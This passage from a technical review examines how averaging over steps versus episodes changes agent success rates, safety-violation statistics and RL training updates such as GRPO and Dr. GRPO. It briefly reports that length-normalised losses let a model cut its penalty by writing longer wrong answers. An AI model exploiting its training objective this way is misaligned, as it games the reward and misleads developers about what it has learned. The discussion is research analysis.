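Comparisons become fairer if every agent has the same weight on the same task. If task t has a fixed weight wₜ and an agent's score on it is yₜ, then

common-weight mean = Σwₜyₜ / Σwₜ

Setting every weight to 1 gives the episode-weighted mean, provided each agent attempts each task once. Researchers who want long tasks to count for more can weight each task by the number of steps a person needs. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a person needs 10 steps for the first task and 20 for the second. Both agents then score (10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4)/30, or 53%, as they should, since they are equally accurate on each task.

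Xue and colleagues recorded these human lengths for their 300 web tasks. They classed 83 tasks of up to 5 steps as easy, 143 of 6 to 10 steps as medium and 74 longer ones as hard. Claude Computer Use 3.7 solved more of the easy tasks than Operator, 90.4% against 83.1%, but fewer overall, 56.3% against 61.3%. Operator therefore solved 53% of the medium and hard tasks and Claude 43%. If easy tasks averaged 4 human steps and the others 10, weighting by human length would give about 57% for Operator and 50% for Claude. Operator's lead would grow from 5 points to 7 because it solved more of the longer tasks.

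Xue and colleagues used human lengths to measure efficiency, not as weights. They divided the number of steps the agent took by the number a person took, then averaged this ratio over the tasks the agent solved. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, while other agents took about as many. But each agent's average covers a different set of tasks, so an agent that solves only easy ones may look more efficient than it is.

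*OSWorld-Human* (2025) combines success and efficiency in one score. It multiplies each task's result by the human number of steps divided by the agent's, and averages over all tasks. Completing a 10-step task in 20 steps earns half credit. A separate penalty for steps wasted on failures depends on the step limit, so changing the limit can change an agent's score. *Odysseys* divides each task's score by the agent's number of steps, without a human reference, because the minimum number of steps for each task is unknown. Both scores count every task once and reward short runs, whereas a common-weight mean does not depend on how many steps the agent took.

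Weighting tasks by the number of steps a person takes has limits. One person's route through a website may be longer than another's, and a task that takes a person many clicks may take an agent a single command. The choice of human reference can therefore change the results, but every agent is scored with the same weights. An agent can't raise the weight of the tasks it solves by taking more steps, or lower the weight of the tasks it fails by giving up early.

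## Safety violations counted per action and per episode

The choice between steps and episodes matters even more for safety violations than for success. An agent that does something unsafe on one step in 200 has a per-step violation rate of 0.5%, but if its episodes last 100 steps, about 39% of them may contain a violation. Papers sometimes use the same name for both figures.

### Three ways to count violations

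Let Vᵢ be the number of steps in episode i that break a safety rule, nᵢ the episode's length and N the number of episodes. There are three common measures:

pooled rate = ΣVᵢ / Σnᵢ

mean episode rate = Σ(Vᵢ/nᵢ) / N

violating share = number of episodes with Vᵢ ≥ 1, divided by N

| Episode | Steps | Violations | Episode's own rate | Any violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 1 | 10% | Yes |
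| Medium | 40 | 0 | 0% | No |
| Long | 150 | 5 | 3.3% | Yes |

For these three episodes the pooled rate is 6/200, or 3%. The mean episode rate is 4.4% and the violating share is 67%.

The pooled rate and the mean episode rate are the step-weighted and episode-weighted means of one score, so the covariance identity gives the gap between them. The violating share replaces each episode's count with a yes or a no, so it is not a weighted mean of that score. Any weighted mean of the episode rates of 10%, 0% and 3.3% lies between 0% and 10%, so no choice of weights could produce the violating share of 67%. If the long episode had one violation instead of five, the pooled rate would fall from 3% to 1%, but the violating share would stay at 67%.

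All three measures appear in published work. In *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs and evaluation methods, Xu (2026) divides total human interventions by total steps, which gives a pooled rate. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) test agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings. They divide the number of collision steps in each episode by the episode's length, then average over episodes. *TANGO* (2026), a paper on a walking robot, defines "collision rate" as the share of episodes with at least one collision.

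*DriveVLM-RL* (2026), on self-driving cars, also uses "collision rate" for the share of episodes with a collision, and adds collisions per 1,000 time steps and per kilometre. The last two measures can also give different results. If two cars each collide once per kilometre but one drives at half the speed, the slower car has half as many collisions per 1,000 steps.

### From a rate per step to a share of episodes

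Suppose every step has the same chance h of a violation, whatever happened on earlier steps. As in the shortcut for estimating task success, the chance of n clean steps in a row is (1 − h)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

| Chance per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |

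For short episodes the result is close to n × h, because few episodes have more than one violation. As episodes get longer, the result rises more slowly toward 100%.

An agent can therefore have a lower violation rate per step than another agent and still commit violations in more episodes. At 1% per step and 20 steps per episode, 18% of episodes contain a violation, compared with 26% at 0.5% per step and 60 steps per episode.

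As with task success, using the average episode length gives a wrong estimate when lengths vary, but here the estimate is too high. If each step has a 0.5% chance of a violation, 33% of episodes in an even mix of 10-step and 190-step episodes will contain at least one, whereas using the average length of 100 steps gives 39%.

Real violations are rarely independent. A robot that has wedged itself against a table may hit it again on the next step. An exact relation shows what this clustering does:

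violating share = pooled rate × mean length / mean number of violations per violating episode

If 1,000 episodes of 100 steps contain 500 violations, the pooled rate is 0.5% per step. The share of episodes with a violation is 50% if no episode has more than one, but only 10% if each violating episode has five. If violations occur independently at each step, the expected share is 39.4%. For a given pooled rate, clustering lowers the share of episodes with a violation but raises the average number of violations in those episodes.

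Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, compared agents in a survival game where killing a harmless animal was a violation. One training method removed the reward from any episode with more than one killing, while another limited the average number of killings per episode. The resulting agents had almost equal pooled rates, with violations on 0.17% and 0.16% of steps, but the first killed more than one animal in 0.4% of episodes and the second in 1.3%.

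Both agents spread their violations more evenly than chance would have. Episodes lasted roughly 330 steps, so if violations had occurred independently at these rates, about 10% of episodes would have had more than one killing. Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another, so a mean rate is the wrong target for this kind of violation. They accept a mean rate for limits on long-run totals, such as power use.

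The violating share also has a limitation, which Pham and colleagues' collision data help to show: it doesn't count repeat violations within an episode. They count a run of consecutive collision steps as one collision event. In one simulator setting, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, so 20 attempts at the same move produce 20 collision steps, one event and one violating episode. Pham and colleagues added a guard that uses depth readings and remembers where the agent got stuck. The memory can prevent the repeats but not the first collision. In this setting, the guard removed 62–98% of collision steps across five agents, but the share of episodes with a collision may not have fallen by a similar amount.

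### SafeManip: violations per opportunity

Steps are a crude measure of a robot's chances to do harm, since it can't drop a cup it hasn't picked up. In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) instead divide violations by the number of times a safety rule applied. They tested five robot control models on 50 kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa365 simulator, and the same five plus two more on 40 tabletop tasks in LIBERO. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

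A monitoring program checks the simulator's state 20 times a second against rules in eight categories. One rule requires a stable grasp until the robot releases the object, and another forbids touching clean items after raw food. Picking up an object is a "triggered event" for the grasp rule, and the robot then either fulfils or violates that rule. After a violation, the program waits for the robot to recover and then starts checking again, so it can record several violations of one rule in the same episode.

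| | Per triggered event, all episodes pooled | Per episode |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Violations divided by triggers | Share of episodes with at least one violation |
| How long | Steps in violation divided by triggers | Average fraction of an episode's steps in violation |

On RoboCasa365, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 12% on atomic tasks, the shortest kind, to 60% on long-horizon tasks. Violations per trigger also rose, from about 0.03 to 0.075, but the time in violation per trigger fell.

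If triggers were independent, the violating share would be 11% with 4 triggers per episode at a 3% risk each, and 61% with 12 triggers at 7.5%. With 12 triggers at 3%, it would be 31%, so in this illustration the first two increases, in the number of triggers and in the risk at each, both contribute substantially to the rise. The real number of triggers is probably higher, because collisions and contacts alone averaged 8.3 to 18.8 triggers per episode, depending on the model. Violations also cluster. In episodes where a model broke the contact rule on RoboCasa365, it did so 3.1 to 4.5 times on average.

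Time per trigger falls in the longer episodes because the number of triggers grows faster than the time spent in violation. Suppose a short episode has 4 triggers and spends 8 of its 200 steps in violation, while a long one has 12 triggers and spends 18 of its 450 steps in violation. Both spend 4% of their steps in violation, and the long episode has more unsafe time in total, but its time per trigger is 1.5 steps rather than 2 because it has three times as many triggers.

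Huang and colleagues report both views because this denominator grows. Someone planning a long task can use the violating share to judge how likely it is to include a violation, but they need violations per trigger to judge whether the robot has become less reliable or has just had more chances to fail. The increase with task length may not hold elsewhere. LIBERO has no long-horizon tasks, and its violating share stayed below 11% in every group of tasks.

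Dividing violations by opportunities can also show that an apparent safety gain came from having fewer opportunities for violations. Huang and colleagues compared three training methods for one model, GR00T N1.5. Between the weakest and the strongest version, success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations and triggers (the opportunities for a violation) both fell by 26%. Violations per trigger therefore hardly changed, staying between 0.049 and 0.055. The stronger version was safer per episode because it fumbled less and so met fewer risky moments, though it handled each one about as safely as the weakest version did.

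The number of triggers depends on the robot's behaviour, just as episode length does. On tasks of similar complexity, failed episodes triggered fewer distinct rules than successful ones but had more triggers in total, because the robots retried and re-grasped. A robot that picks up a cup ten times and lets it slip once has a violation rate of 10%, while one that picks it up once and lets it slip has a rate of 100%. A robot that stalls at the start may have no violations. For this reason, Huang and colleagues also report coverage, the share of a task's relevant rules that an episode triggers.

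On both benchmarks, ranking the models by per-episode violation rate gave the same order as ranking them by violations per trigger. The choice of denominator did change which hazards stood out. On RoboCasa365, collision and contact rules were triggered much more often than the rule about releasing objects stably, but the risk per trigger was similar.

The violation counts seem trustworthy within the simulators. When Huang and colleagues ran the program on human demonstrations, it flagged 81 violations, and a human reviewer confirmed all of them. However, the program reads exact object positions and contacts, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

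### SafeVLA-Bench: how often and how long

Two hazards can affect similar numbers of episodes but very different numbers of steps. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports both counts for 22,500 episodes from LIBERO and RoboCasa-365. Its rules set limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for an object the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object it is carrying. Each step lasts a twentieth of a second.

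| Violation | Simulator | Episodes with a violation | Median share of steps in violation, violating episodes | Median longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive force | LIBERO | 12.2% | 0.8% | 1 step |
| Object pushed aside | LIBERO | 9.7% | 31.1% | 42 steps |
| Excessive force | RoboCasa-365 | 40.3% | 1.6% | 4 steps |
| Object tilted | RoboCasa-365 | 46.9% | 17.0% | 57 steps |

On LIBERO, more episodes involve excessive force than involve pushing an object aside, but force violations appear to take up far fewer steps. If every violating episode had the median exposure, force violations would take up about 0.1% of an average episode's steps, compared with about 3% for displaced objects.

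Neither the per-action count nor the per-episode count measures harm. An object pushed 6 millimetres stays in violation until something moves it back, so an early push adds more violating steps than a late one, while a 500-newton impact may last only one step. Fan and colleagues therefore add a severity score based on how far the worst violation in each episode exceeds its limit.

The minimum duration for counting a violation also affects the results. When Fan and colleagues counted excessive force only if it lasted at least two consecutive steps, 64% of the force violations on LIBERO disappeared, as did 30% of those on RoboCasa-365. Among the fifteen LIBERO models with success rates above 90%, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 18–28% to 10–22%.

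Across both simulators, 58% of failed episodes contained a violation, compared with 22% of successful ones. Some of this difference may come from length, because failed episodes run until time is up, so the robot has longer to break a rule. Length is unlikely to explain all of it, since in Huang and colleagues' tests, which used different rules, failed episodes had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per trigger as successful ones.

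### Counts from agents in use

Statistics on deployed agents usually count either tool calls or sessions. A tool call is a request to run a command or use other software, and is roughly a step. A session is a continuous period of work with a user, and is roughly an episode, although it may include several tasks.

Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy counted tool calls. According to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a summary of the study, 80% of calls made through the company's public API had safeguards, 73% had a human in the loop and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An irreversible call isn't necessarily a violation, but the rate of such calls measures how often a mistake could be permanent.

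The 0.8% figure is a share of tool calls. The share of sessions that include an irreversible action also depends on how long sessions are and how the actions cluster. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites earlier research that recorded more than 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 coding sessions, or about 59 per session. If irreversible actions occurred independently in 0.8% of calls, 38% of sessions of that length would include at least one. If they came in groups of ten, about 5% would. Anthropic can't calculate the actual share from its data because it has no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions.

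Percentages of calls are also hard to combine. If 27% of calls have no human in the loop and 0.8% are irreversible, about 0.2% would be both if the two properties were independent. But developers may well require approval for irreversible calls in particular, which would make the true figure lower.

Conversely, the share of sessions with a failure doesn't give the failure rate per action. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) analysed logs from a workshop that taught data curators to use coding agents. Some kind of agent failure occurred in 75 of 153 sessions, or 49%. The 153 sessions contained 5,816 tool calls, about 38 each. If every failure involved a different call, at least 1.3% of calls failed, but with four failures in each affected session the figure would be 5.2%. A workshop organiser can use the 49% to estimate how often participants will run into trouble, but an engineer can't infer the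 reliability of each call from it. It would probably also rise if the sessions were longer.

A user may have many sessions, so a rate per session can understate what one person experiences over time. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is about 1.7 sessions per person, although users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The data must therefore leave out most of these people's sessions, so counting the affected users in it would greatly understate how many meet a given problem over several months.

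For code, the amount of output can be a more useful denominator than calls or sessions. *SWE-chat* (2026), which collected coding sessions from hundreds of real users, compares security vulnerabilities per line of code that users commit (save to the project's permanent record). This rate measures the risk in the finished software and doesn't depend on how many calls the agent needed. But it leaves out flawed code that users noticed and deleted. There may be a lot of it, since only 44% of agent-written code in the 6,000 coding sessions mentioned above survived into the final commits.

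## Length weighting in the training of agents

Training an agent also averages over episodes of different lengths, and the choice of weights affects what the agent learns. If failed episodes are longer than successful ones, weighting every step equally puts more weight on discouraging failures than on encouraging successes. Weighting every episode equally removes this imbalance, but a mistake in a long episode then has less influence than the same mistake in a short one. Researchers disagree about which is better, and experiments with agents have supported both choices.

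### One advantage for every step

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that earned high ones. Many agents learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a reward at the end, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An attempt's *advantage* is how far its reward exceeds the group's average, usually in units of the standard deviation:

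advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A sensible click in a failed attempt gets the same −0.58 as the mistake that caused the failure, because the final reward doesn't show which step was responsible.

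### Averaging the loss

The *loss* is the number that training is meant to reduce. The software calculates a loss for each token and averages these into one figure. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes two training runs that differ only in the line of code that does this averaging. The model's answers become concise in one run and rambling in the other.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives an example with two sequences. The first has 5 tokens with a total loss of 14, or 2.8 per token, and the second has 10 tokens with a total loss of 19, or 1.9 per token. Weighting the two sequences equally gives a mean of 2.35, while pooling all 15 tokens gives 33/15 = 2.2. The first mean corresponds to episode weighting and the second to step weighting, with tokens in place of steps.

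An agent's episode usually contains several responses, one per step, so there are more ways to average. *ARLArena* (2026), a paper on the stability of agent training, lists four schemes. The table includes three of the options in use and a fourth that replaces the average with a sum.

| Method | Weight of one token | Weight of a whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average by token | Same for every token | Proportional to its tokens |
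| Average by response | Smaller in long responses | Proportional to its steps |
| Average by episode | Smaller in long episodes | Same for every episode |
| Sum of tokens, divided by a constant | Same for every token | Proportional to its tokens |

Suppose that in the group with 2 successes and 6 failures, the successes last 10 steps, the failures last 20, and all responses are equally long. If every episode counts once, the successes contribute 2 × 1.73, or about 3.5, and the failures contribute the same amount in the opposite direction. If every step counts once, the successes contribute about 35 and the failures about 69, twice as much because they are twice as long. At any success rate, when the group mean counts each attempt once, step weighting multiplies the failures' total weight relative to the successes' by the length ratio Δ.

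*EviRover* (2026) describes this problem for agents that search and inspect images. GRPO centres the advantages to sum to zero within each group, but averaging by token brings back an imbalance whenever length correlates with advantage. Repeated inspections and unsuccessful attempts lengthen an agent's episodes, so the agent's own behaviour determines the weights, as in online evaluation.

### The case for counting every token

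GRPO originally averaged the loss within each response and then across responses. Two papers criticised this within days of each other in March 2025. In both, models were trained to solve mathematics problems in a single response, so each response was a whole episode.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives two reasons for averaging by token rather than by response. When every response has the same weight, each token in a long response counts for less, so the model learns less from good long solutions. It is also penalized too little for bad long ones, which often contain gibberish and repetition. The researchers found that this made both response length and the randomness of the model's output grow unhealthily.

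Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to dividing by response length at all. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, the division gives each token in the longer answer a tenth of the penalty. A model can therefore reduce the penalty on each token by making its wrong answers longer. Among correct answers, short ones get more encouragement per token. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may cause part of the growth in response length during training, which many researchers had taken as a sign of developing reasoning skills.

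Their version, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that nearly every attempt gets right or nearly every attempt gets wrong. They found the same division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, an older training method, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because all sequences have the same length.

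A good theoretical argument supports them. Training aims to raise the average reward per episode, which provides a target for comparing the two means that evaluation lacks. The probability of an episode's text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The direction of change that raises average reward fastest depends on this sum, not on the sum divided by length. Every episode already counts once in the average reward, and a long episode has more influence on the update only because the model made more choices in it.

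However, an update that is right on average can be unreliable in a single batch. *EviRover* points out that a few very long episodes can dominate an average over tokens. The usual measure of the effective number of episodes is the actual number divided by 1 + c², where c is the coefficient of variation of episode length. For seven episodes of 10 steps and one of 50, this gives 4.5 effective episodes instead of 8. The ratio of time-mean to space-mean speed in traffic has the same form, 1 + c², with c calculated from speeds instead of lengths.

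Token weighting has had only a small measured effect on accuracy. The complete DAPO method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%. Switching to token averaging accounted for one percentage point of that gain, from 41% to 42%, although the researchers say it also made training more stable. Liu and colleagues mainly report shorter wrong answers with no loss of reasoning performance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports their explanation. In its experiments with a related training method, a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones.

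A much larger comparison, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. It found that details such as loss averaging mainly affect how efficiently a model learns and hardly change the performance it eventually reaches. If that holds for agents, a poor choice of weights would waste computing power without limiting what an agent can eventually learn, unless the training run collapsed partway.

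Averaging by response, or by action, is a compromise. It makes a step's weight independent of its token count, but long episodes still have more weight because they contain more actions. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, point out that under token averaging, a six-token action has twice the weight of a three-token action with the same credit. Their method for dividing credit among actions beat a comparable one under both token and action averaging, but the margin was larger under action averaging, by 1.4 points on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

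### Credit for tool calls

Length weighting can have a large effect on an agent's training signal. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model that could run Python code, on the DAPO-Math collection of mathematics problems. Each of the 500 batches contained 16 problems with eight attempts at each, and the loss was averaged over tokens. Accuracy on test problems reached 39.0% after 200 batches, then fell to 26.6% by the end. A reference model without tools scored 35%.

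| | Batches 1–200 | Batches 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that used a tool | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Tool calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Tool calls per successful attempt | 1.134 | 1.158 |
| Tool calls per failed attempt | 1.131 | 2.026 |
| Length ratio in turns (calculated) | 1.00 | 1.40 |

Counting the final turn without a tool call that every attempt has, failed attempts in the last 300 batches were 1.40 times as long as successful ones. This difference in length is why the success rate described earlier was 25.2% by attempt but 19.8% by turn. In the first 200 batches the ratio was almost exactly 1, so the two rates must have been nearly equal.

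Failed attempts became longer partly because the model retried after errors. In tests at the end of training, it made another tool call on the next turn after 89.4% of failed first calls, compared with 11.9% of successful ones. If the final answer was wrong, the retries got a negative advantage too, even when the code ran correctly.

The researchers then measured the total credit that training gave to tool calls. An attempt's tool credit is its advantage multiplied by the share of its tokens in tool calls. Suppose a successful attempt has 100 tokens, 20% of them in tool calls, and an advantage of +1, while a failed one has 400 tokens, 15% of them in tool calls, and an advantage of −1. Weighting the two attempts equally gives an average credit of (0.20 − 0.15)/2 = +0.025. Weighting them by token count gives (20 − 60)/500 = −0.08, so training would on balance discourage the tool calls in these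 attempts.

This reversal was common in the real run. In 368 of the 500 batches (73.6%), tool credit was positive when each attempt counted equally and negative when each token did. The opposite happened in only five batches. Credit was negative in 8.2% of batches under attempt weighting and 80.8% under token weighting. Over the last 300 batches, mean credit was +0.023 under attempt weighting and −0.017 under token weighting.

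Of the 368 reversals, 109 came in the first 200 batches, when successful and failed attempts had the same average number of turns. Differences in tokens per turn probably explain many of these early reversals. Failed attempts already had about 24 more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, a difference that later grew to 122. Having the same average number of turns therefore doesn't guarantee that successful and failed attempts get equal weight when the software averages by token.

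These figures don't prove that length weighting caused the decline in accuracy, because the researchers didn't train a second model with equal attempt weights for comparison. They calculated both kinds of credit on the same batches, all from a run that averaged by token. The model's rate of tool use rose slightly while the quality of its calls fell.

Their remedy kept token averaging but corrected the advantages of tool-call tokens and gave the model extra practice on calls from earlier successful attempts. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.9% to 43.5%. On a smaller model, removing only the part that offsets negative tool credit lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, which is better evidence than the overall gain that negative credit does harm. Training the smaller model with Dr. GRPO instead of the standard method made little difference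 (29.0% against 28.6%). Both methods give long attempts more weight, so this comparison doesn't test equal weighting.

### The case for counting every episode once

Many training systems split an episode into separate examples, one per turn, to keep the model's input short. Episodes that produce more examples or tokens then unintentionally get more weight. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment*, Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) argue that an episode's weight should be chosen deliberately, and they give every episode the same total weight, however many turns or tokens it has.

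Two attempts at one task in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, illustrate the problem. One succeeded in 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, and the other failed after 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. The failure accounts for 78.1% of the turns and 79.5% of the tokens.

Length can enter the calculation through the group mean used to calculate advantages, if the software counts an episode's reward once for every turn, and through the average of the loss. For these two attempts, with rewards of 1 and 0, the group mean is 0.5 by episode but 14/64 = 0.22 by turn. The lower mean gives the success an advantage of +0.78 and the failure an advantage of −0.22, before any division by the standard deviation. This largely offsets the failure's greater weight in the loss, so correcting only the group mean or only the loss can make the imbalance worse.

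The second column below shows the pair's weighted average advantage under each combination, calculated from the lengths above. The other columns show success rates on ALFWorld after 150 training updates for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

| What counts each episode once | Average advantage, example pair | 1.5B model | 3B model | 3B model, mean of two more runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.01 | 73.4% | 74.2% | 70.3% |
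| Group mean only | −0.29 | 38.3% | 61.7% | 66.8% |
| Loss only | +0.28 | 76.6% | 77.3% | 81.6% |
| Both | 0 | 82.8% | 81.2% | 86.3% |

Correcting only the group mean lowered success in every column, probably because it removed the offset and left long failures dominating the loss. Correcting both the group mean and the loss gave the best final results, although correcting only the loss led to faster learning early on.

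On WebShop, a simulated online shop, successful and failed episodes have similar lengths, so the covariance identity predicts little difference between the weightings. The full method raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger one's from 64.8% to 57.0%. These changes may be mostly due to chance. The scores correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 128 test tasks, so a fall of 7.8 points is 10 tasks. The main ALFWorld gains, at 9 and 12 tasks, are about the same size, but the two extra ALFWorld runs make the benefit there more convincing, since both improved by more than 15 points.

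Zhang and colleagues also compared the updates that each weighting would produce from the same batches. In a WebShop batch where failed and successful episodes had almost equal token counts, the updates were nearly identical. In ALFWorld batches where failed episodes had 2 to 9 times as many tokens as successful ones, the updates differed in size, and correcting the group mean moved the model in a direction partly opposite to the one produced by correcting the loss.

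AsyncWebRL, a method for training web agents cited by Zhang and colleagues, deliberately takes the opposite approach and weights each episode in proportion to its length. This is meant to give long failures more influence, so that the agent learns to finish efficiently. The choice of weighting therefore depends partly on whether a long failure is worse than a short one. If every extra step costs money or risks damage, penalizing long failures more heavily may be useful.

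### The MobileGym experiment

*How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared response averaging with equal episode weights for phone agents, using the same starting point for both. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct in MobileGym, a simulator of phone apps. They also compared the full environment with a pruned one that removed functions a task didn't need, such as the stopwatch when the task was to set an alarm.

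Wang and colleagues tested both agents in the full environment. Pruning raised success from 51.6% to 56.1%, but the improvement came from tasks whose training environments they hadn't changed. Successes on those tasks rose from 101 to 128 out of 213, while successes on the pruned tasks fell from 97 to 96 out of 183. They suspected that long episodes on the prunable tasks were damaging skills that the agent used on other tasks.

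To test this, they took one checkpoint, a copy of the agent saved after 12 of 16 training batches in the pruned environment, and continued training it in four ways. Two runs used the full environment and two used the pruned one. Within each pair, one run averaged the loss over all responses, so that a 12-step episode had four times the weight of a 3-step one, and the other gave every episode equal weight. The test consisted of 153 instances of tasks that the agent had practised before the checkpoint but not afterwards, so it mainly measured whether the agent kept its skills. The checkpoint itself solved 81 of the instances.

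| Environment after the checkpoint | Response averaging | Equal episode weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 62 | 80 |
| Pruned | 80 | 70 |
| Pruned minus full | +18 (+11.76 points) | −10 (−6.54 points) |

The pruned environment gave better results than the full one under response averaging but worse results under equal episode weights, and the difference between them changed by 18.30 points. Equal weights prevented nearly all the loss of skills in the full environment but caused a loss in the pruned one. With response averaging in the full environment, the agent failed 24 instances that the checkpoint had solved, and got stuck in a loop on 21 of them.

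Pruning worked by changing which episodes were long, not by shortening episodes overall. Under response averaging, the pruned continuation produced slightly more responses than the full one (4,196 against 3,997) and almost the same number of training successes. On the prunable tasks, failures had 56% more total weight than successes in the pruned environment, but only 8% more in the full one. Wang and colleagues conclude that in the full environment, agents often succeeded after long detours through functions they didn't need, and that response averaging reinforced the detours.

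They then equalised the weights of only some episodes:

| Episodes given equal weights | Full | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 80 |
| Failures only | 66 | 80 |
| Successes only | 64 | 81 |
| Prunable tasks only | 79 | 80 |
| Other tasks only | 64 | 71 |
| All | 80 | 70 |

In the full environment, the agent solved 18 more instances with equal weights on all tasks, and 17 more with equal weights on the prunable tasks alone. This is strong evidence that length weighting on the prunable tasks caused most of the loss. The explanation about detours is less certain. If long successes were the main problem, reducing only their weight should have produced most of this improvement, but the agent solved only two more instances. It improved substantially only when both successes and failures on the prunable tasks had equal weights.

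The reversal also nearly disappears on the complete test of 465 instances. The pruned environment led by 234 successes to 191 under response averaging and trailed by 219 to 221 under equal episode weights, so equal weighting removed pruning's advantage but didn't make pruning clearly harmful.

The swing on the 153 instances went in the same direction for all three random seeds. But the experiment covers one 4-billion-parameter model in one simulator, and each continuation lasted only four batches. Wang and colleagues recommend judging a pruned environment together with the training objective, because which environment did better depended on how they weighted the episodes.

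## Choosing an average and putting error bars on it

The right average depends on the decision. For someone about to give an agent a task, the episode success rate, with every episode counted once, estimates how likely the agent is to finish it. Someone who checks the agent's actions one by one needs the step-weighted mean, which estimates the share of actions that are correct. That mean is 60% in the original example, so if its three episodes were typical, 1,000 actions picked at random would include about 400 mistakes. A reviewer who relied on the episode-weighted mean of 75% would expect only 250.

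| Question | What the grader scores | What counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Will the agent finish the next task? | Whole tasks | Every episode |
| How many of the next 1,000 actions will need correcting? | Single steps | Every step |
| How accurate is the agent in a typical run? | Single steps | Every episode |
| If each action costs the same, what share of the bill pays for finished work? | Whole tasks | Every step |
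| What share of the work's value will get done? | Whole tasks | Every dollar |

All of these answers depend on the test tasks resembling the reader's own. A team that mostly has long tasks should look at the agent's success rate on long tasks rather than the step-weighted mean, which gives extra weight to any episode that ran long, including episodes where the agent got lost on a short task.

### Two targets in medical trials

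Medical statisticians face a similar choice in cluster-randomised trials, which assign treatments to whole groups of people (clusters), such as the patients of one hospital. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a fictional trial with three clusters of 10 participants, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 3 if every cluster counts equally and 1.4 if every participant does. In agent evaluations, an episode corresponds to a cluster and a step to a participant.

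Kahan and colleagues treat the two averages as separate quantities to estimate. For a trial of a hospital policy meant to reduce deaths, they recommend the participant average because it gives the effect on the whole population of patients. In a trial meant to stop doctors prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, each doctor is a cluster, and the cluster average may also be of interest because it describes the effect on doctors' habits.

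An estimate is biased only relative to a target. When effects vary with cluster size, a plain average over clusters is unbiased for the cluster average but biased for the participant average, and the reverse is true of a plain average over participants. The same holds for an agent's episode-weighted and step-weighted means.

Statisticians call cluster size *informative* when it is associated with the outcomes in the cluster. The two averages give different values for the difference between two treatments only if that difference varies with cluster size. So on offline benchmarks, step weighting does not change one agent's lead over another if long tasks lower both agents' scores equally. An odds ratio, however, can differ between the two averages even if it is the same in every cluster.

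Some common statistical models estimate neither the step-weighted nor the episode-weighted average. Mixed-effects models, and a related method that assumes equal correlation within clusters, weight each cluster (here, an episode) by the precision of its data. For a simple mean, that weight is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of steps in the episode and ρ is the correlation between steps in the same episode. The weight is proportional to n when ρ is 0 and equal for all episodes when ρ is 1. With ρ at 0.2, the three episodes in the original example would get a mean of 68%, between the step-weighted 60% and the episode-weighted 75%. More data would not remove the discrepancy. A researcher who fits such a model to agent steps may therefore unintentionally report a third average.

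Evidence on how often the choice of average matters in medicine is thin. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed a trial of blood transfusion rules in six hospitals. The participant-average and cluster-average effects differed by more than 10% for 5 of 17 outcomes. Among the continuous outcomes, the largest difference was in patients' ratings of their own health, with an effect of 4.15 by participant and 2.84 by hospital. Both confidence intervals were many times wider than that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The hospitals had between 91 and 201 patients each, whereas the lengths of an agent's episodes often vary by much more.

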